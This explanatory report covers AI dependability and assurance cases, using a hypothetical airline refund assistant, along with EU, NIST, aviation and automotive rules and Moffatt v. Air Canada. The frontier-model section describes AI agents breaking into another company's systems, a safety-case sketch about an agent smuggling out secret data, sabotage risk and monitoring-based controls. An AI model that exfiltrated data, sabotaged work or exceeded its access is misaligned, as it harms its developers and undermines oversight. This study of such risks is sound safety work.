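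Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, recruited 1,626 people online to judge beer or book reviews or answer logic questions with help from an AI system about as accurate as they were. On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI system 84%. People who saw the system's suggestion and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the words behind each suggestion were also highlighted, their accuracy was 88%, which was not significantly different. Across the tasks, explanations made people more likely to accept the suggestion whether it was right or wrong, so the gains from right suggestions were roughly cancelled by the losses from wrong ones.

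Many earlier studies had reported that explanations helped. Bansal and colleagues noticed that the AI system in those studies was much more accurate than the people and would have done better alone. Anything that made people agree with it more often would have raised their score, even if they understood nothing. Participants in Bansal and colleagues' own study also liked explanations that did not help. Among those judging beer reviews, 70% of those shown one type of expert-written explanation found the AI system useful, compared with 57% of those shown only its confidence, but the explanations did not make them more accurate.

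Specialists may also gain little from explanations. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time unaided, 87.7% with the AI system's prediction, and 88.5% when the system also highlighted the relevant parts of the image. The gain from highlighting was not statistically significant.

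Explanations can also make people reject good options. In *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 evaluators screened 48 innovations with no AI, with an AI recommendation alone, or with a recommendation and a written rationale. The study found evidence that the rationales may have led evaluators to reject more of the promising but unconventional ideas.

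Haag's meta-analysis combines 33 experiments from 27 articles. Compared with AI advice alone, adding an explanation improved people's performance by 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% range of 0.01 to 0.16. If accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, that would be a gain of less than one point. The gain was 0.05 in the experiments with the lowest risk of bias, which was not statistically significant, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. The type of explanation made no significant difference. The analysis covers only classification tasks and measures only accuracy, so explanations might still save time or help people learn. It also does not treat written reasoning as a separate type of explanation.

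### Whether the explanation makes checking cheaper

Explanations do help in some conditions, even though their average effect is small. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit. In five experiments, 731 people looked for the exit from a maze with help from a simulated AI system that was right 80% of the time. The explanation highlighted the system's proposed path, which went through a wall when the answer was wrong.

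In small and medium mazes, the highlighted path made no clear difference to overreliance. In large mazes, which took much more effort to solve, it reduced overreliance. Describing the path in words ("left, up, right") did not help in medium mazes, because participants had to trace each step themselves. Explanations that were easier to check reduced overreliance more, and so did paying people more for correct answers.

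The same reasoning applies to the airline's clerks. Suppose 2% of the assistant's $320 refunds are wrong. Checking one then saves $6.40 on average if the clerk catches every mistake. Working out a refund from the beginning takes her eight minutes at a dollar a minute, so the check costs $8, more than it saves. If the assistant shows the fare clause, the amount paid and earlier refunds side by side, with links to the airline's records, she may need only one minute. Three paragraphs of fluent argument might take her six minutes, and she would still have to look up the clause.

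This account fits Bansal and colleagues' results, since reading a highlighted review takes about as much effort as reading the review. But the mazes were an unusually favourable case, because every wrong answer came with a visible flaw. Real systems can give a plausible explanation for a wrong answer, and some mistakes, such as a bad choice of hotel, don't break a clear rule the way a path through a maze wall does. Cau and Spano (2025) found differences between people. When an AI system was wrong and unsure, explanations reduced overreliance among people who do not enjoy demanding thought but increased it among those who do.

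### When an explanation is evidence

An explanation is evidence for an output only if it tends to look different when the output is wrong. Suppose 20 of the assistant's 1,000 draft refunds are wrong, and a clerk who checks the explanations finds flaws in those for 15 of the wrong drafts and 10 of the right ones. Of the 975 drafts she passes, 5 are wrong, so the error rate falls from 2% to about 0.5%. If she finds flaws at the same rate in right and wrong drafts, the explanations don't help her tell them apart, though they may make her feel more confident.

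The airline can test whether explanations help its clerks catch mistakes. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* describes giving doctors shuffled, faulty explanations in ten cases without telling them. The airline could do the same with its clerks in a trial that issues no actual refunds. If the clerks approve just as many wrong refunds with shuffled explanations as with real ones, the real ones are not helping them catch mistakes.

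An explanation is useful to an engineer if it leads to a repair that works, even if it omits other causes. If the assistant's reasoning cites an old policy page, for example, she can replace the page and run the same requests again to check the repair. An explanation can also reveal cases in which the assistant reached a correct refund from the wrong page.

Claims about future behaviour need much more evidence. Sensible explanations for 3,000 correct decisions do not alone lower the 1 in 1,000 limit that those decisions support, because the next decision may have a different cause. A readable model is an exception, since its rules cover every input and reviewers can check them all. For a language model, an explanation is more useful as a source of hypotheses to test. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest repeating a decision with a different race or gender assigned to the person and comparing the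 results. The airline could likewise remove a customer's claim about a promised refund and see whether the assistant still pays. This test shows whether the claim affected the decision, regardless of the assistant's explanation.

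## Assurance cases: combining the evidence

The airline now has test results, a proof about its payment tool, an outage log and trials of the assistant's explanations. None of these alone shows that it is reasonable to let the assistant pay refunds. An assurance case is the argument that connects them to that conclusion. When the conclusion is about safety, engineers usually call the argument a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

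A *claim* is a statement about the system or its surroundings that can be true or false. *Evidence* is a record of something that people observed or tested. The *argument* is the reasoning for why the evidence supports a claim, and why several subclaims together establish a larger one. An *assumption* is a further claim that the argument needs and that also needs evidence, for example that next year's customers will ask for the same things as last year's.

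A *defeater* is a reason the argument might fail. *Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2020) describes two kinds. An undercutting defeater breaks the link between evidence and claim, for example if the airline tested an older version of the assistant. A rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false, such as a bank statement showing that a customer received the same refund twice.

### A case for the refund function

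Suppose the airline's top claim is that, for the next twelve months, the assistant is dependable enough to handle refund requests from logged-in customers. The airline supports this claim with a subclaim for each attribute.

| Attribute | Subclaim | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Availability | Customers can get refunds 99.5% of the year | The airline's own outage log and trials of the switch to a second model provider |
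| Reliability | At most 1 refund request in 1,000 leads to a wrong action | 3,000 representative refund requests with no wrong action |
| Safety | The payment tool pays no refund above $500 without human approval | A proof that the tool applies the limit to the total refunded on each booking |
| Confidentiality | No customer sees another customer's data | Tests of the permission checks, and a review confirming that the customer's identity comes from her login |
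| Integrity | No booking changes without that customer's authority | A proof that the tool requires her confirmation, and a comparison of the change log with customers' requests |
| Maintainability | Staff can restore the previous version within an hour | Timed practice runs |

The claims must also hold when someone attacks the system, so the airline adds the results of tests in which skilled people tried to obtain strangers' bookings and refunds.

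The top claim follows from the six subclaims only if together they cover every unacceptable failure. The airline can check this against its hazard analysis. One hazard was that the assistant might deny that a cash refund is available. If "wrong action" means only a wrong payment, no row covers that hazard, so staff have to define the term to include wrong advice.

A reviewer then raises a defeater. All 3,000 tests used the first provider's model, but a second provider's model takes over when the first is down, about 44 hours a year. At 50,000 refund requests a year, the second model would handle about 250. If it got 10% of them wrong, it would make 25 mistakes, half the year's allowance of 50.

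The airline could repair the case by testing the second model as thoroughly as the first, or by changing the system so that the second model only drafts refunds and a clerk approves each one. Suppose it chooses the clerks, who work 16 hours a day. During the other eight hours, a failure of the first provider would now stop refunds. If outages are spread evenly over the day, refunds would be unavailable for about 35 hours a year, including outages of the database and payment tool. That is within the limit of 43.8 hours, but repairing the reliability claim has reduced the margin for availability.

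The case should also list what *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* calls refresh triggers, the changes after which the airline needs new evidence. A new model version would be one, though the proof about the payment tool would remain valid.

### Why one attribute cannot make up for another

The top claim requires all six subclaims to be true, so the case fails if any one of them lacks support. An average score could hide that failure. If the airline scored each attribute out of 100, a system with five perfect scores and a zero for confidentiality would average 83, even though it would show other people's bookings to anyone who asked.

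Even when every subclaim has good evidence, confidence in the whole case is lower than confidence in each subclaim. If the airline is 95% confident in each of the six subclaims, its confidence that all are true could be as low as 70%. *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP* (2024), which applies Bloomfield and Rushby's method, states that confidence in a case cannot be reduced to a single attribute or measurement.

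One piece of evidence can make up for weakness in another when both support the same claim. If a guard checks every payment order, the airline has to show less about the model, because the guard and the model both affect the rate of wrong payments. High uptime can't make up for weak evidence of confidentiality, because it supports a different claim.

### When requirements conflict

A system that stops whenever something looks wrong is safer but less available. OpenAI adopted a strict version of such a rule after its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026), staff who receive an alert about a likely violation of a critical security boundary must pause the activity unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. OpenAI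 estimates that the monitoring adds 20% to the computing needed to run the models it covers.

Suppose the airline's payment tool stops all refunds when the number of blocked orders jumps, and false alarms trigger this 12 times a year for an hour each. This raises the total from 35 hours to 47, which is over the limit. Hiring night clerks would reduce it to about 34. The airline could also accept a lower availability target for refunds. It should not quietly raise the alarm threshold until the total is within the limit.

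Bloomfield and Rushby note that logging may be a critical function, because investigators need the records after a failure. They cite Horizon, the British Post Office's computer system, whose failures were difficult to demonstrate conclusively. But the assistant's transcripts also contain passengers' illnesses and travel plans, so the airline could keep full transcripts for only 30 days and, for two years, a short record of each refund with the amount, the fare clause and the software versions.

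Protecting logs against tampering makes the conflict worse, because if nobody can alter a log, nobody can delete the record of a passenger's illness from it. One solution is to encrypt each transcript with its own key and destroy the key after 30 days. The log stays intact, but nobody can read the old transcripts.

Adding a second provider cuts the model's downtime from 44 hours a year to about 4.6, but another company then receives customers' messages. The second provider receives half a million requests a year if the airline divides traffic equally, or about 5,000 if the airline switches to it only during outages. The airline can test the second model on invented bookings to avoid exposing customers' data.

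*Opening the system to auditors.* An auditor who sees more can judge the case better but can also leak more. Mint's *The Signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs* reports that Anthropic gave staff from METR "employee-like access" but withheld some categories of information, including its model designs, because they might leak. METR also worked inside OpenAI during a pilot and said OpenAI had redacted some of the findings it could share. An outside reader cannot tell whether the missing material would have changed the conclusion. The airline could let auditors read transcripts on its own premises with passengers' names removed, and the case should list whatever they did not see.

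For each conflict, the case records the options, the choice, the reasons, the remaining risk, who accepted that risk and what would reopen the decision. Bloomfield and Rushby use the term "risk owners" for the people responsible for understanding and controlling hazards. At the airline, the risk owner should be an executive with the authority to shut the assistant down, and preferably one whose bonus does not depend on launching it. Even then, the executive accepts a risk of disclosure that falls mainly on passengers, who have not seen the case.

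### Assurance 2.0

In ordinary assurance cases, an argument step often shows only that its subclaims make the larger claim likely. Bloomfield and Rushby propose a stricter method, Assurance 2.0, in which the subclaims should guarantee the larger claim wherever possible. If they don't, the people writing the case must add the missing assumption and support it. During development, they can add a placeholder claim that something is missing, and it stays visibly unsupported until someone deals with it. In the refund case, the assumption that six subclaims cover every unacceptable failure would be a separate claim, with the hazard analysis as evidence.

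The method also judges evidence by how well it separates a claim from its opposite. One measure that Bloomfield and Rushby discuss, from the philosophers Kemeny and Oppenheim, is

weight = [P(*e* | *c*) − P(*e* | not *c*)] / [P(*e* | *c*) + P(*e* | not *c*)]

Here P(*e* | *c*) is the chance of seeing evidence *e* if claim *c* is true. Suppose a good assistant would pass an easy trial 99% of the time and a bad one 90% of the time. Passing has a weight of only about 0.05. On the 3,000 representative requests, an assistant that averages one mistake in 3,000 has a 37% chance of a clean result, and one exactly at the airline's limit has a 5% chance. A clean result has a weight of about 0.76, even though the good assistant is much less likely to achieve it than to pass the easy trial. Bloomfield and Rushby generally advise against calculating such numbers in practice and recommend asking the question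 informally, with answers such as "low" or "high".

Bloomfield and Rushby require a finished assurance case to be indefeasible, which means that its writers have dealt with every doubt they identified and are sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. Small doubts may remain if someone has examined and consciously accepted them. The airline can accept that its clerks might misgrade one test in 10,000, but it cannot leave the second model untested and unguarded, because that could overturn the reliability claim.

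The standard depends on how hard people have searched for doubts, because they can only address the ones they have thought of. It also leaves the people applying it to decide which doubts count as small. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025) shows this with a case about the misuse of AI for cyberattacks. One claim was that monitoring would detect all novel attacks within a day, and the evidence for it had a defeater. To work through the example, the paper assumed that the remaining doubt was minor and concerned how quickly the monitoring detected attacks, not whether it could detect them. It found no threshold in Assurance 2.0 for how strong evidence must be, and concluded that practitioners have to set their own.

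### Safety cases for frontier models

*Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposed that developers of the most capable models use safety cases to explain why a system is safe enough to develop or deploy. In 2025, researchers at the UK AI Security Institute published sketches of such cases for imagined systems. One, written with Redwood Research, concerned an agent that works inside an AI company and might try to smuggle out secret data. Its main evidence would come from a red team that builds versions of the agent designed to steal data and runs them in a copy of the workplace. The argument holds only if the red team brings out the model's full ability to steal, the controls work as well in real use as in the test, and the developer extrapolates cautiously. Another sketch argued that training an agent through debate could make it honest enough not to sabotage research, and listed research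 that would have to succeed first.

In October 2025, Anthropic published a pilot report on sabotage by its own models and concluded that the risk of a catastrophic outcome was very low but not completely negligible. The company's 2026 safety policy calls for broader Risk Reports every three to six months. According to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, these reports are to contain threat models, evidence, safeguards and reviews of past decisions. He adds that Anthropic can change the policy at any time, so the policy's value depends on trust in the company.

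OpenAI went further in one respect by applying the idea to training. In September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring structured safety documents before any frontier reinforcement learning run may continue. Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. OpenAI called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be difficult to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

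According to 卜's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, on the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn, the documents should cover how training discourages bad behaviour and how the company contains and monitors the model. A colleague then looks for flaws in the argument, estimates the risk independently and writes a dissent, which the training team has to answer. The research lead, the head of safety and the chief scientist review the result, and each can veto the run. If a new vulnerability might invalidate the case, OpenAI should be ready to pause every affected run immediately.

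The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that the guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning, not to use of the model inside or outside the company. They describe what a case should contain but do not make one for any particular model. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) stated that the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use or from internal use to public release.

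Mowshowitz, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, welcomes the September proposal but doubts that following all of it would make an adequate case for a sufficiently advanced system. He worries about arguments that list the risks and address them one by one, because the list may be incomplete. Assurance 2.0 would require evidence that the list is complete, which is hard to obtain for a model whose abilities are still growing during the run.

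### Confirmation bias and the Nimrod

Nancy Leveson criticised safety cases in 2011 because people who have to argue that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is. She argued that engineers should try to show that the system is unsafe. The standard example is the Nimrod, a British military surveillance aircraft. In September 2006, one caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died.

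The Nimrod aircraft had a recent safety case. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official inquiry, concluded in 2009 that a careful safety case would have revealed the danger of fuel reaching a hot pipe. The people who prepared the Nimrod's case had assumed that the aircraft was safe because it had flown for 30 years, and the work had become a paperwork exercise. The manufacturer handed the case over with about 40% of the hazards still open, and an independent adviser had supported the work without checking it properly.

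Bloomfield and Rushby accept that confirmation bias is a danger and consider competent outside reviewers a good defence, but note that these reviewers usually arrive late. In Assurance 2.0, they therefore make the search for defeaters part of every step and suggest writing a countercase, a full argument that the top claim is false. At the airline, someone outside the project would argue that the refund function is not dependable, which would give them a reason to ask which model pays refunds during an outage. *A Taxonomy of Real-World Defeaters in Safety Assurance Cases* (2025) offers a starting point for finding defeaters, with categories drawn from published cases, though its usefulness to reviewers is still untested.

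This answers Leveson's objection only if the challenger has the time, skill and freedom to find serious problems. The Nimrod's adviser was only nominally independent. OpenAI's dissent comes from a colleague, and its own executives hold the vetoes. An airline can at least test its reviewers by planting ten flaws in a copy of the case, such as a test report for the wrong software version. If a reviewer finds eight of the ten, along with four previously unknown real flaws, probably about one real flaw remains, provided the planted flaws were no easier to spot than the real ones.

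## How law, standards and audits use these properties

An airline that writes an assurance case voluntarily can choose its own claims, limits and reviewers, but a contract or law can dictate them. To make a property such as availability enforceable, a rule has to name the property, set a measurable requirement, state what evidence counts, appoint someone to judge that evidence and specify a consequence for failure.

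A contract can specify the property, the limit, the evidence, who checks it and the penalty in one paragraph. For example, the airline's model provider might promise 99.5% availability each month, as measured by the airline's outage log. An accountant whom both companies accept checks the log, and the airline gets back a tenth of its fee for any month below the limit. Laws on AI seldom specify this much, and usually name the property but leave someone else to set the limit.

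### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

The EU adopted its AI Act in 2024. The Act bans some uses of AI, such as social scoring, and sets detailed requirements for high-risk systems (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025, *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*). A system is high-risk if it is a safety component of certain regulated products, or if it poses a significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights in a listed area, such as education, employment or law enforcement.

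The airline's refund assistant is probably not high-risk, because customer service is not a listed area. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the Act, also clarifies that a system intended solely for user assistance or service efficiency is not a safety component. But if the airline bought an AI system to rank cabin crew applicants, that system would be high-risk.

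The hiring system would then have to comply with Article 15, which requires "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" and consistent performance throughout the system's lifecycle. The full text on the European Commission's *Article 15* page contains no figure for any of these. The provider, the company that puts the system on the market, must state in the instructions how accurate the system is and which measures of accuracy were used. A provider that declares 80% accuracy has met this duty, but someone still has to decide whether 80% is appropriate for choosing cabin crew.

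Article 15 also requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies, which Nolte and colleagues interpret as the meaning of an "appropriate" level of robustness. The required level depends on the system's purpose and the state of the art, so it can rise as technology improves. But the Act lets providers balance its requirements against one another and leave an acceptable residual risk.

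The Act treats accidental and deliberate causes differently. Its robustness requirement covers accidental causes, while its cybersecurity requirement covers attacks, against which a system has to be only "resilient". Suppose the hiring system stops working because it receives too many applications at once. The stricter robustness wording applies if genuine applicants sent them on the last day, but the weaker cybersecurity wording applies if an attacker did, even though the system is equally unavailable either way. Nolte and colleagues suggest that the difference may be deliberate, because providers have less control over attackers than over their own systems.

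The choice of measure can matter as much as the required level. Suppose testers give the hiring system 1,000 applications, 100 of them from qualified people. It finds 90 of the qualified applicants and rejects all 900 others, so its accuracy is 99%. When the testers change the layout of the CVs, it finds only 60 of the qualified applicants, and its accuracy falls to 96%. A provider can then report that the new layout lowered accuracy by only three percentage points, even though the share of qualified applicants the system finds fell by 30 points. Nolte and colleagues warn that a model may appear more robust under some measures than others, and Article 15 leaves the choice of measure to the provider.

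The Act also does not define "consistent" performance. Nolte and colleagues suggest that it could mean little variation in accuracy or robustness over time, but add that how much variation is acceptable depends on the context. A system that is wrong 40% of the time every month would be consistent in this sense, so consistency is useful only if the system is also accurate enough.

### Properties without thresholds

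The main American framework, the AI Risk Management Framework, is voluntary. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a government agency, published it in 2023. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), a chapter of the framework, lists seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. Three concern whether a system works, whether it is safe and whether it withstands attacks and other disruptions. The other four are accountability, explainability, privacy and fairness. The chapter leaves the choice of measures and exact thresholds to human judgement. It also describes trustworthiness as only as strong as its weakest characteristics, which fits the rule in assurance cases that one attribute cannot make up for another.

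NIST takes several definitions from ISO/IEC TS 5723, an international vocabulary of trustworthiness. ISO/IEC 27000, which defines terms for information security, and ISO/IEC 25010, which describes the qualities of software, fill the gaps in the table below.

| Attribute | EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | NIST framework | ISO/IEC documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Availability | No separate requirement; Article 15(4) mentions backup plans, and 15(5) covers attacks | Part of "secure and resilient" | 27000: authorised users can get access on demand |
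| Reliability | Article 15(1) and (3): appropriate accuracy, consistent performance, declared accuracy levels | "Valid and reliable" | TS 5723: performs as required, without failure, for a given time in given conditions |
| Safety | Article 9: residual risk must be acceptable | "Safe" | TS 5723: does not endanger life, health, property or the environment in defined conditions |
| Confidentiality | Article 15(5): measures against confidentiality attacks | "Secure and resilient" and "privacy-enhanced" | 27000: no disclosure to unauthorised parties |
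| Integrity | Article 15(5): resilience to unauthorised alteration, including data and model poisoning | Part of "secure and resilient" | 27000: accuracy and completeness |
| Maintainability | Article 72: monitoring after release; a new assessment after a substantial modification | No separate characteristic; "safe" covers the ability to modify a system or shut it down | 25010: how effectively and efficiently people can modify a product |

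None of these provisions sets a failure rate, partly because the same law covers exam marking and medical devices. A limit of 1 wrong result in 1,000 might be too strict for any human examiner to meet and far too lax for a device that controls a patient's breathing.

The EU planned to supply the missing detail through harmonised standards, which are technical documents that European standards bodies write and the Commission approves. Following them is voluntary, but a system that meets them is presumed to comply with the Act. The Commission asked for them by 30 April 2025, but the standards bodies missed the deadline. Nolte and colleagues want the standards and the Commission's guidelines to explain how to choose an accuracy measure and how much consistency to require. A standard could still prescribe only a method of measurement, in which case the provider would have to justify the level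 it chose.

NIST's guidance is also changing. Its *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023) now carries a notice that a revision is in progress. In a July 2025 plan, the White House told the agency to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes TEVV-Athlon, a draft method that helps organisations design their own evaluations instead of using one standard test. Comments closed on 6 October 2026. The National Law Review describes a preliminary draft profile from December 2025 that applies NIST's existing cybersecurity framework to AI. These documents give organisations a better procedure for setting a limit, but each organisation still has to choose the limit itself.

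### Aviation

Aviation regulators set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Testing can't verify a target that strict, so they also prescribe development methods. DO-178C, the industry's main software standard, lists 71 objectives for software whose failure could be catastrophic and 26 for software whose failure would have only minor effects. One objective, tracing the program's code to its requirements, is impossible for a neural network.

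The EU's aviation regulator, EASA, has been developing a substitute called learning assurance. Developers would have to justify their choice of training data, control and document the training, and show that the model performs as required on data it has not seen. EASA's proposal NPA 2025-07 set out detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. EASA expects these specifications to maintain the current level of safety, so a learned component would not get a more lenient target just because it is harder to analyse.

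These specifications are also how Article 15 will affect aircraft. Most of the AI Act does not apply directly to aviation, but the European Parliament and Council amended the EU's aviation law so that the Commission must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it makes rules for AI safety components. Aviation authorities keep their own procedures for approval and enforcement.

Aviation has firm targets for aircraft, but EASA's method for the AI inside them was still a draft in September 2026. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the agency had yet to respond to comments on its first proposal, and a second was to follow. A concept paper it published in June extended the work to Level 3 systems, the most automated in EASA's classification.

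### Road vehicles

Car safety standards divide hazards by cause. ISO 26262 covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a broken sensor. For the most critical functions, it gives a target of less than one dangerous random hardware failure in 100 million hours. ISO 21448, a full international standard since 2022, covers hazards from foreseeable misuse and from designs that cannot cope with a situation even though nothing has broken. In the Uber crash in Tempe, for example, the system repeatedly misjudged the pedestrian's path but reported no failure.

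Under ISO 21448, engineers sort driving situations by whether they are hazardous and whether they are known. They redesign the vehicle to address known hazards and search for unknown ones by testing in varied conditions. The manufacturer must set a criterion for acceptable risk and work out how much testing would show that the vehicle meets it. The standard describes how to do this but does not impose a number.

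ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, extends this work to AI. Engineers following it derive requirements for the AI component and its training data from the safety requirements on the whole vehicle, then build an argument that the component meets them. The specification also covers monitoring after release. It too leaves the acceptable failure rate to the manufacturer. Because it is a publicly available specification, ISO must replace it with a full standard or withdraw it within six years.

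The European Commission's 2022 regulation on automated driving systems gives an indicative limit of one death per 10 million hours of operation, though manufacturers may justify other measures. At an average of 30 miles an hour, this is about 3 deaths per billion miles. Suppose the airline ran 100 driverless shuttle buses between terminals for 16 hours a day. It would need about 30 million hours without a death, or 51 years of service, to show with 95% confidence that the buses met the limit. Showing compliance therefore requires other evidence too, as it does in aviation.

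### Who checks, and from when

For most high-risk uses in the areas listed in the EU AI Act, including hiring, the provider assesses its own system. The provider prepares the technical documentation, judges whether the system meets the requirements and applies the CE mark to declare that it does. National authorities can investigate later, but no outsider has to test the system before its release.

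Some systems must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation that a national authority has designated to assess products. Among the listed areas, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may currently need one. For AI in regulated products, the requirement depends on the law for that product. The European Parliament and Council state that a high-risk AI component does not automatically make an outside assessment compulsory. The manufacturer may still rely on harmonised standards instead if the product's own law allows it.

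Notified bodies must also show competence in the relevant technology. The 2026 amendment introduced codes for the types of AI each body may assess, and it places agents in a category for emerging technologies. Bodies already approved under certain product laws may, under certain conditions, assess high-risk AI in those products for 18 months while they seek the new designation. A body with expertise in medical devices may therefore assess a learned component before completing the designation procedure for AI.

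The high-risk duties were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the standards and many of the national authorities were not ready. The amendment moved the date to 2 December 2027 for systems in the listed areas and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. According to the law firm Cooley, the amendment entered into force on 27 July 2026.

Older systems may be exempt even after the high-risk requirements take effect. If a provider first sells a hiring system in November 2027, it can keep selling identical copies without meeting the requirements until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. The exemption spares providers from recertifying old products, but it also gives them a reason to postpone repairs that would count as significant changes.

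Other parts of the Act already apply. Since 2 August 2026, systems that deal directly with people have had to tell them that they are AI, unless this is obvious. Mondaq's *AI Act Implementation* puts the maximum fine for large companies at €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The disclosure rule is the Act's most direct requirement on the airline's refund assistant, which could comply with it and still give a customer the wrong refund.

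Developers of general-purpose models have had duties on documentation and copyright since August 2025. Those whose models pose systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk and provide an "adequate" level of cybersecurity, another requirement with no numerical threshold. The Commission has sole authority over these models and has been able to fine their developers since August 2026.

The amendment also clarified the powers of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises this field. With some exceptions, it has sole authority over AI systems whose provider, or another company in the same group, also developed the underlying general-purpose model. It can request information, inspect premises, accept binding commitments and impose fines. If the airline's assistant came from the company that developed its model, the AI Office would supervise that company, while national authorities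 would still supervise the airline.

### Outside auditors in the United States

American proposals have concentrated on who audits AI developers and what developers gain from being audited. California's SB 813, as introduced in 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private organisations to certify developers. Certified developers would have gained a legal defence in lawsuits over injury or property damage. If certifiers measured how often a system caused harm, the defence would reward developers whose systems caused less of it. If they reviewed only the developer's procedures, an injured person could lose a claim because of evidence that had little to do with the failure that hurt her.

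AB 1405, another California bill from 2025, would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency and allowed the public to report their misconduct. This addresses a weakness, since anyone can call themselves an AI auditor and the company being audited usually chooses and pays them. But enrolment does not determine what an auditor must test or what failure rate is too high.

The main federal initiative is a voluntary White House accord on internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The Associated Press reported on 29 September 2026 that leading technology companies had signed it. The accord provides for someone to examine the evidence, but it has no legal force, so a company that breaks its promise faces no legal penalty under it.

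### Moffatt v. Air Canada

A customer can hold an airline to account without any AI law. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and he asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket immediately and apply for the reduction within 90 days. This was wrong, because the airline did not give the reduction after travel, as another page on the website, linked in the chatbot's answer, explained. Moffatt flew and applied for the reduction, but Air Canada refused.

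He took the case to British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, which decides small claims. Air Canada in effect suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected this in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), because the chatbot was part of the airline's website and the airline was responsible for everything on it. The tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees.

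The tribunal found Air Canada liable for negligent misrepresentation. The airline owed Moffatt a duty of care, its chatbot gave him false information, he reasonably relied on it, and he lost money as a result. The tribunal also found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate. It saw no reason why a customer should have to check one part of the website against another.

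*Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* classifies the chatbot's error as a component failure, a matter of where the information came from and how reliable the service was. The chatbot's overall reliability made no difference to Moffatt's loss. An assistant that just meets the limit of 1 wrong action per 1,000 requests could take 1,000 wrong actions a year if it handled a million requests. If each caused a loss as large as Moffatt's, the total would be about C$650,000.

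Evidence of dependability could still matter in such a case, because the legal standard was reasonable care, not perfection. An airline could show the tribunal its test results, log of policy changes and procedure for keeping the chatbot and the website consistent. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of its chatbot, so the case does not show whether good evidence would have been enough. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how a tribunal can enforce an obligation without a numerical threshold, by examining one answer and ordering compensation.

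### Fairness, legitimacy and contestability

Dependability's six attributes leave out fairness and accountability, both of which NIST includes. Without a fairness check, an average error rate can hide serious harm to one group. Suppose the airline's assistant handles 100,000 requests and gets 80 wrong, which is within its limit. If 5,000 of the requests come from customers who write poor English, and 60 of the mistakes affect them, their error rate is 12 per 1,000, compared with about 0.2 per 1,000 for everyone else.

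A defender of dependability can reply that the specification was too crude. The airline could apply the limit to each group separately and test whether the system meets it using about 3,000 representative requests from each group. EU law already partly supports this approach by requiring a high-risk system's documentation to report accuracy for the specific groups of people on whom the provider intends it to be used.

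This reply works once people have agreed on what fairness requires, because engineers can test whether the assistant meets a requirement but can't use those tests to decide what the requirement should be. NIST observes that standards of fairness differ among cultures and applications, and that a system with balanced predictions may still be inaccessible to people with disabilities. For example, equal error rates don't help a blind customer who cannot use the airline's chat window.

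Legitimacy concerns whether an organisation should use a system at all. The AI Act bans social scoring however accurate it is, and a more dependable social scoring system could be worse because it would harm more people. Dependability engineers do not claim to decide which services should exist. But a regulator with plenty of data on failure rates and no agreed test of legitimacy may focus mainly on failure rates.

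Contestability means that people affected by a decision can challenge it. The airline can specify part of this, for example by promising that a clerk will review every disputed refund within five days, and it can measure how often it keeps that promise. But if the clerk always sides with the assistant, the airline could meet the deadline every time and customers would still have no real appeal. Moffatt succeeded because he could take his dispute to someone outside the airline.

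### Trustworthiness as acceptable risk

Johann Laux, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argue more broadly in *Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence and the European Union AI Act* that the EU promises trustworthy AI but in practice treats a system as trustworthy when its risks are acceptable. Acceptability is a yes-or-no judgement made largely by experts, whereas trust comes in degrees and develops over time. Trust also depends on what people think of the institution that uses the system, so a benefits office with a history of unfair decisions will not regain the public's trust by buying certified software.

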